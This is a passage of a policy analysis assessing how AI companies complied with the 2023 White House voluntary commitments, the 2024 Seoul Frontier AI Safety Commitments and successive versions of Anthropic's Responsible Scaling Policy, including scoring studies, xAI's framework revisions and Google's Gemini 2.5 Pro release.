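Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 66.7%. OpenAI got the same score in a different way, with a point for limiting access but none for insider threats. Meta scored zero because it said it intended to protect its weights but gave no evidence that it had done so.

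The overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that a company met. OpenAI came first with 25, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. Anthropic met one fewer indicator than OpenAI, so a clear sentence about access to model weights in one policy document could have tied their scores.

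The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the published conference version. That version's abstract gives 54%, and the abstracts of other versions give 52% or 53%. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

The average for model-weight security differs more, at 17% in the conference abstract and 22.9% in the results. With 16 companies and three indicators, those figures correspond to 8 and 11 points out of 48. The longer version gives Palantir three points by default, on the grounds that it is not a frontier developer, whereas the abstract lists Palantir among 11 companies with zero. Those three points would account for the whole difference. Only the lower figure fits the count of 11 companies at zero.

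### What public documents can show

A score of zero on an indicator means that the researchers did not find sufficient published evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. They acknowledge this, and note that the companies never promised to publish most of the information. They defend the method by pointing out that the companies made high-profile public promises and have spoken in favour of transparency. A company could also raise its score by publishing more.

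That is a fair argument for expecting disclosure, but missing evidence doesn't show that a company broke a commitment. Melissa Heikkilä's 2024 reporting for MIT Technology Review offers better support. She asked the seven original signatories directly about their progress, and six replied, according to Wang and colleagues. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. Since even direct questions produced little evidence on some commitments, silence on company websites probably does not explain all the low scores.

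Secrecy is a stronger objection for security, because detailed descriptions of a company's defences could help a thief. The researchers accept that full transparency would be unwise, but reply that each security indicator was met by at least one company from public documents, so others could probably disclose more without harm. This is persuasive for disclosing that a safeguard exists, as Anthropic gave little away by indicating that it had an insider-risk programme. But the lack of similar disclosures from the other 15 companies does not show that they have no such programme, and it would be surprising if large technology companies with valuable trade secrets had none.

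The study may also have marked companies down for models that the commitments did not cover. It assessed each company's flagship model, partly because the July text names several flagships. For Microsoft this included Phi-4, a small model that was not obviously more powerful overall than GPT-4, so Microsoft could argue that the text it signed did not require a safety report on it.

Other scoring choices favoured the companies. Cohere, Nvidia and Scale AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the commitment is to test every major release within scope. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

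A yes-or-no score also does not measure how thoroughly a company carried out a commitment. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, largely because of its published report on the o1 model. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. Such rushed testing would not clearly breach the commitment, which sets no minimum length or standard for tests.

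The study credits OpenAI with extending its bug bounty to problems with its models, while Transformer reports that the programme excluded them. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the article, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He said the promise about bounties was so vague that even a programme excluding many model problems arguably complied. If he is right, both assessments could be describing the same programme.

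It is even harder to tell what the commitments changed. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. The researchers searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, so some of the conduct they credited may have come before the promise. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did and whether it differed from what they would have done anyway. This would help, although a company has an obvious interest in attributing its good conduct to its promises.

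The 53.3% average is therefore best understood as measuring how much relevant conduct the companies had documented. It does not mean that they kept about half their promises, and it is very little evidence of how much the promises improved anyone's safety.

### Cheap and costly commitments

Scores on individual indicators are more informative than the average. These are some of the highest and lowest in the conference version:

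| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team every listed type of risk | 2 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

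All 16 companies reported their models' abilities, which also helps to advertise them. They also all belonged to a forum, a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Membership required little of them, and the researchers found no evidence that they used the consortium to share sensitive information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing with government, by agreeing to give the institute access to their models for testing.

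This is roughly what one would expect if companies mainly kept the promises that took little money or effort. But companies also have reason to keep quiet about some of the more demanding practices. An insider-threat programme is both expensive and sensitive, so a score of 1 out of 16 could mean either that companies haven't set one up or that they haven't disclosed it.

Bounties are a better test because they only work if outsiders know about them, so secrecy cannot explain why companies averaged only 34.4% on this commitment or why eight of them scored zero. The money involved is also small for companies of this size. A more likely obstacle is that outsiders paid to look for faults may find embarrassing ones, which the company then has to fix. Transformer found that the bounties run by Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model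 into ignoring its safeguards.

Cost does not explain all the scores, however. Helping citizens understand AI is fairly cheap, yet no company earned the point for it. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers gave OpenAI no credit because the fund's stated purpose covered AI's capabilities and left out its nature, limitations and impact. The zero here probably reflects a strict reading of the text more than unwillingness to pay.

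Watermarking had the highest average of any commitment, at 92.2%, but this is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and so received full marks by default. The other eight still averaged 83.9%. Six of them sat on the steering committee of the industry body that develops a common standard for labelling content. A shared standard reduces the disadvantage of acting alone, which may partly explain why companies did well on this commitment.

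### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the first group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. This is plausible, because the government had approached the leading developers first and written the July text around their kind of work. Companies that mostly do not build large models had less to test and report.

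The companies' scores split even more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. Its six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Membership itself was enough to earn two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. But those two are worth only 6.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap.

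Inflection, the only early signatory outside the association, scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early did little by itself. The six leading developers had more staff, more public attention and more reason to worry about regulation, any of which could have led them to sign early, join the association and publish more.

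### After January 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration took office and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. As Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the companies' commitments. By their own terms, the commitments would last until new regulation came into force, and rescinding the order introduced none. But the officials who had obtained them were gone, and the White House pages that set them out were archived with a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

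In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute at New York University, asked signatories what they were doing to keep their promises. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon eight days after the change of administration, writing that the company continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments" and mentioning red-teaming, industry partnerships and watermarks. Most of the security measures in the reply protect customers' data, but the security commitment concerns the company's own model weights.

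Google had replied on 17 January, three days before the change, addressing each commitment in turn. On model weights, it described its secure infrastructure and a new industry coalition but did not say whether it limited access to the weights or had an insider-threat programme. It also wrote that its commitments built on work it had started in 2014. That may well be true, and if so, it is harder to attribute Google's later actions to the commitments.

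No signatory appears to have publicly renounced the commitments since then, and no authority appears to have tried to enforce them. Neither is very surprising, because the text names no enforcer, much of it is too vague to support a case, and a company had little reason to renounce it openly when it could quietly stop complying. When the government wanted new assurances from developers, it negotiated a separate White House accord in September 2026.

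Nobody has repeated the scoring in a way that would show whether companies did less after the administration changed. The evidence Wang and her co-authors collected ends on 31 December 2024, less than three weeks before Biden left office.

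## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

None of the White House commitments obliged a company to hold back a dangerous model or to let a government examine one before release. Britain sought early access for governments at the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and leading developers agreed that governments could help test new models before release. The British government recorded this understanding in a statement by the summit's chair, which companies did not sign and only partly honoured. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute a new model before release. Google was a partial exception, as it had given the institute earlier generations of its Gemini models to evaluate (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

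The British and South Korean governments obtained a firmer promise at a second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to 20. The signatories were more international than those of the White House commitments and included xAI, which had not joined the earlier commitments.

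### A promise to set thresholds and stop

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, sets three outcomes for companies. They are to manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be open with outsiders, including governments. Eight numbered paragraphs describe how. Companies also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights, in a list that closely follows the White House commitments.

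The Seoul commitments introduced risk thresholds. Under paragraph II, each company sets out the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It should explain how it chose that point, give specific examples, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". Under paragraph IV, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. Before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, each company had to publish a safety framework showing how it was meeting the commitments.

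The promise to stop is much harder to keep than anything in the White House text, because a company might have to abandon a nearly finished model while its rivals carried on. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The text states that it "should be possible to assess" whether this has happened, but gives no one outside the company that job. A company could therefore comply by setting its thresholds so high that no model is likely to reach them.

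The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that has fallen behind could argue that they don't cover its models, much as it could under the White House text. Companies may also change their approach if they announce the change publicly and give reasons. The text contains no penalties. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but told Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, that regulation would have to accompany it.

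### Who published a framework

Publishing a framework is a small burden compared with stopping work on a model, and it was no burden for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already adopted frameworks when they made the promise. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only one more by September 2024, from the coding company Magic, which had not yet signed. Most of the other signatories waited for the deadline. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a draft that month.

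Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table sorts the signatories by home country, using the list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* for the first 16.

| Home country | Signatories | Published | Not on METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.ai, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai |
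| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | None |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the 20 had not honoured the commitment. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) named only six companies that had failed to publish a framework, leaving out IBM and Samsung. Perhaps those two had issued general statements about AI governance that only some reviewers count as frameworks. In February 2026 Williams and Freund still counted 12 companies, including Anthropic, that had published frameworks, and none of the others appears to have published one since.

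American companies did best, but they were the largest group, and several already had a framework or a team that could write one. Mistral missed a deadline tied to a summit in its own country, but it was the only European signatory, so its failure shows little about European companies in general. It may have written an unpublished framework, because developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give one to the EU's AI Office.

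None of the three Chinese signatories published a safety framework. Two of them had joined only three days before the deadline, but they still had not published one nine months later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, records that China declined to sign the governments' declaration in Seoul, though it did sign the one in Paris. Alibaba and DeepSeek never joined the company commitments. The pledge could therefore give little reassurance to American developers that worry about Chinese competition.

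Most of the companies that did not fulfil the commitment to publish a framework never announced, as far as is known, that they would not do so. Some may have concluded that they had nothing to report because they did not build frontier models, which would be a narrow reading of the commitment. That argument is not absurd for a company such as Samsung, but it is hard to see why a company would promise a framework for frontier models if it did not expect to have any.

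No government seems to have publicly tracked whether companies kept the commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, lists its last update as 7 February 2025, when it added the four new signatories, three days before the frameworks were due. Nonprofits tracked compliance instead, including The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog that graded the first 16 signatories just after the deadline. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus. In all, ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. They included Meta, which had published a framework, so publishing one was not enough to satisfy the watchdog.

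### Thresholds and conditions for halting

The table uses METR's comparison to show which of the 12 frameworks state the capability thresholds and conditions for halting that the companies promised in Seoul. The last column gives each framework's overall score from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development | Score |
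|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
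| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Nine frameworks contain thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three, so by METR's count, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published the main elements that all of them had promised.

Cohere's document has none of the three. METR notes that the document concentrates on risks in particular fields, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, instead of catastrophes. Cohere says it excludes some of the gravest risks, including AI systems that copy themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. That is a reasoned position, but Cohere had committed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". Nvidia's document also emphasises risks in particular fields and has no capability thresholds.

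METR records whether a framework contains an element, not how firmly the company commits to it. Stelling and colleagues tried to measure firmness too, scoring each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave "we will" more credit than "we may consider". On the policy for halting development, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less.

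Even those four had qualified their promises:

- OpenAI committed to halt development at its most dangerous capability level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about deployment. It removed the commitment to pause alone in 2026.
- Meta committed to stop if it could not reduce the risk, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
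- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Measurable thresholds are rarer still. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help to an attacker is meaningful. OpenAI was more precise about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is met if a generational improvement in its models, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. An outsider with OpenAI's internal data could check that. No company set a comparable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

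These low scores should be interpreted with care. The companies did not promise in Seoul to quantify their thresholds, so a clear threshold stated in words could satisfy the commitment. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, and a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. They assessed published frameworks, not conduct, and the version of Anthropic's framework they scored is no longer in force. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. These caveats do not explain the basic gaps, because METR used a much less demanding test and still found that thresholds and halt conditions were missing.

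### Whether a rival's conduct can excuse a company

The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but OpenAI and Anthropic both included terms in their frameworks that could let them relax a safeguard if another developer went ahead without one. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure their risk against their competitors', standards could fall across the industry.

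Such a rival clause withdraws part of the promise in paragraph IV, read plainly, because a model remains just as capable of helping to make a biological weapon after another company releases a similar one. But the text also allows companies to define thresholds by "estimates of risk" and "other relevant risk factors", so a company could say that it counts only the risk its own model adds to the world. If a rival's unprotected model were already available, a second one might add too little risk to cross the threshold.

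This defence is consistent with the wording, but it leaves the pledge weakest in a close race, when a promise to stop would do most to restrain a company. Signatories that wanted such an exception could have asked for it in Seoul, where the governments and other companies could have objected.

### xAI's draft and its missed deadline

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, which quotes a report by TechCrunch, describes an eight-page document setting out the company's approach to safety. According to TipRanks, an investment site, critics objected that the draft gave no specific ways of reducing risk and applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI had set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final version. It missed that deadline too, as The Midas Project pointed out.

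In July xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, even though, as Fortune (2025) noted, it had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities. xAI published its final framework in August, six months after the Paris summit. Stelling and colleagues compared it with the draft and found that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds, some of which Grok 4 already exceeded in tests of hacking ability. xAI had also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards, and now said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

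xAI has a partial defense. Its draft was open to change, and if it covered only later models, Grok 4 did not breach it. Even if the draft did cover Grok 4, exceeding a threshold would have required stronger safeguards before it required xAI to withhold the model. The August framework also defines catastrophic misuse, as causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues thought its step-by-step account of how AI could assist a biological or chemical attack was the best in any framework, and METR still counts it among the frameworks with thresholds.

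If xAI's draft was the framework it had promised, xAI weakened it a month after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's limits. The Seoul text required public reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. If the draft did not count, xAI had no framework until half a year after the deadline. The missed deadlines and the missing report on Grok 4 are quiet non-fulfilment, and the removal of the thresholds is rewriting.

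The timing makes this rewriting harder to defend as an honest correction. xAI might have learned that its original tests measured danger poorly, which happens often enough in a young field, but it could have said so and published better ones. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI was correcting poor tests or moving a limit because its product had exceeded it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the parliamentarians' complaint

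Whether Google kept its commitments depends on what counts as releasing a model. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety testing. Google DeepMind told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation, saying that the company had not published a report because it considered the model an "experimental" release.

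On 16 April, three weeks after the model entered public use, Google published a six-page model card summarizing how it had built and tested the model. The card did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to external testers on 28 April without naming them, and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the American or British government institutes had examined the model. A longer technical report followed in late June.

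On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, had organised the complaint, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to treat any model the public can use as deployed, publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and state which governments and other outsiders had tested each model, and when.

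Google rejected the accusation. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and other outside testers checked Google's models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release on 25 March.

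The weaker of PauseAI's two charges is that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the paragraph calls for outside evaluation only "as appropriate". The institute's late access shows how little remained of the Bletchley understanding that governments would help test models before release, but it does not by itself breach the Seoul text.

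The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. Google could have done this in one sentence but took five months. Paragraph VII allows companies to withhold some sensitive information, but Google eventually identified the testers, so confidentiality is not a convincing reason for the delay. Google's best defence is that the text sets no deadline for explanations or reports. However, a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a new model, and the White House text, which Google had also signed, called for a report on each significant public release.

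Google defected by reading its commitments narrowly when it called a model "experimental" while offering it to everyone. It also quietly left a commitment unfulfilled by not disclosing government testing, which it partly corrected in August. OpenAI made a similar argument to Google's that spring when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan notes that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. The parliamentarians singled out Google, which has its AI headquarters in London, but it was not the worst offender, since its eventual disclosures were fuller than xAI's for Grok 4 at release.

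Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be fast, first and dominant. This pressure probably contributed, although Google never gave competition as its reason and claimed to be ahead on benchmarks when it released the model. A company that leads its rivals may still let its safety reporting slip, because it has a reason to release quickly if it expects them to catch up within weeks.

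### No model withheld under a Seoul threshold

As of December 2026, no signatory appears to have publicly withheld a model for crossing an intolerable-risk threshold set under the Seoul commitments. The thresholds have still had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards as its models approached a dangerous level, the kind of step described in paragraphs III and IV. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models, but the company has not disclosed whether a threshold was the reason.

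One explanation is that companies have always reduced the risk enough to continue, so the promise to stop never applied. The other is that vague thresholds and self-assessment let companies avoid ever finding that they must stop. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record which is true, because in both cases the company releases the model and states that the risks are acceptable. Grok 4 came closest to a visible test because the draft contained figures to compare it with, but xAI removed them after releasing the model.

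### What later summits did with the pledge

The Paris summit, where the companies were supposed to present their frameworks, put much less emphasis on safety. Nolan and Kahn report that the American vice-president, JD Vance, called there for "pro-growth AI policies" to take priority, and that the United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain had started the summit series and co-written the Seoul pledge, so the companies faced less political pressure to keep their promises when they fell due.

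India was to host the next summit in February 2026, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Neither meeting appears to have renewed the commitments, set a new deadline for the missing frameworks or formally withdrawn the pledge. The Seoul text has no expiry date, and Google still claimed to comply with it in August 2025, so the commitments remain in place, at least on paper. Laws in California and the European Union have since made part of the duty to write a framework legally binding.

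Companies have made newer pledges outside the summits. In September 2026 six developers signed an accord with the White House on audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" for human-centred AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traces the principles to a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland about two months earlier. These five companies had already signed in Seoul and published a framework.

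## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its 2026 revision

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, committed the company "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic signed a similar promise in Seoul eight months later. It has issued eight revised versions of the policy since the first, and the one in force in December 2026 has no unconditional promise to pause.

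### How the 2023 promise worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic counted thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, for example, as a catastrophe.

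Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level, so a gap in them would stop training. Deployment measures, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, had to be ready before anyone used it. Anthropic called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

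Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4, but promised to define the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model. It warned in its 2023 announcement that ASL-4 might require solutions to open research problems, in which case the company would have to wait until somebody found them.

A footnote also said that a model's level could fall if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because other companies' models were equally dangerous. Anthropic wrote that if a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom.

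Anthropic kept the power to amend the policy and promised to use a formal process. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. Consultation does not give the trustees a veto, and nobody outside the company's governance has any say in the changes.

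### Changes before 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the 2026 rewrite. The table lists the changes that most loosened or narrowed it. The reasons come from Anthropic's changelog for the policy, and the last column gives the natural objection to each.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them | A dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer |
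| October 2024 | Early self-replication ability triggers more testing, not ASL-3 safeguards | Ability at that level did not justify the safeguards | An automatic trigger became a matter of judgement |
| October 2024 | A reasoned case that a model is safely below a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests go out of date and may miss new dangers | Outsiders lost a fixed standard to check |
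| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Anthropic could reach ASL-3 without knowing where it must stop next |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Anthropic made the change just before a launch |

The October 2024 changes look mostly like honest corrections. Anthropic published them with a list of its own shortfalls, including one round of tests finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. Anthropic also doubled the deadline it had missed, which invites suspicion, but the miss was small and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily.

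The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal a model. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with ASL-3 safeguards.

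Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft of the model. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an employee who copied the weights and posted them online would also give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic did not disclose whether its security would have met the earlier standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lowered the requirement to launch on time.

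The promise to pause survived these changes, but with more exceptions. The 2025 version let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures if these gave the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, which it expected "should rarely be necessary". It needed to meet only the security standard to continue training. By then the policy also had a clause about competitors, which allowed the kind of excuse that the 2023 footnote had ruled out.

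### The old and new wording

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the basis of the policy. The table compares the earlier texts with the current version, 3.4.

| Subject | 2023 or 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (2025) | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", and commits to delay only in certain competitive situations |
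| Acceptable risk | Safeguards must "keep risks below acceptable levels" (2025) | Anthropic explains whether risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world" |
| Careless rivals | Their models' dangers do not make it "acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk (2023) | On its strictest recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

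| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with the second-highest of RAND's five security levels |
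| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out irreversible sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Fund ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical development work, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports | Protect models against leading states and against every insider, including the chief executive |

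For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's column of plans for itself nearly matches its column of recommendations for the industry, because it expects to meet its own recommendation. The columns differ most on automated research, where Anthropic thinks the danger could grow fastest. Nine months after deciding that its own security need not stop sophisticated insiders, Anthropic recommended that all companies in the industry guard even against their own chief executives. This is consistent with its earlier decision because the recommendation applies to much more capable models, but Anthropic does not promise to meet the stricter standard alone.

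Anthropic also accepted new disclosure requirements. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. About once a year, an outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One was to build an internal system that could find ways past Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had started with only moderate confidence that it could. This suggests that a non-binding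 target can drive safety work, although Anthropic set the target and judged the result.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model or will have one imminently, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
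- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

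Neither commitment to delay applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, because it then has no significant lead and at least one competitor cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic also needs clear or strong evidence about other companies before it must delay, and it acknowledges that it will often lack this information. It does not define a significant lead in months or by any other measure.

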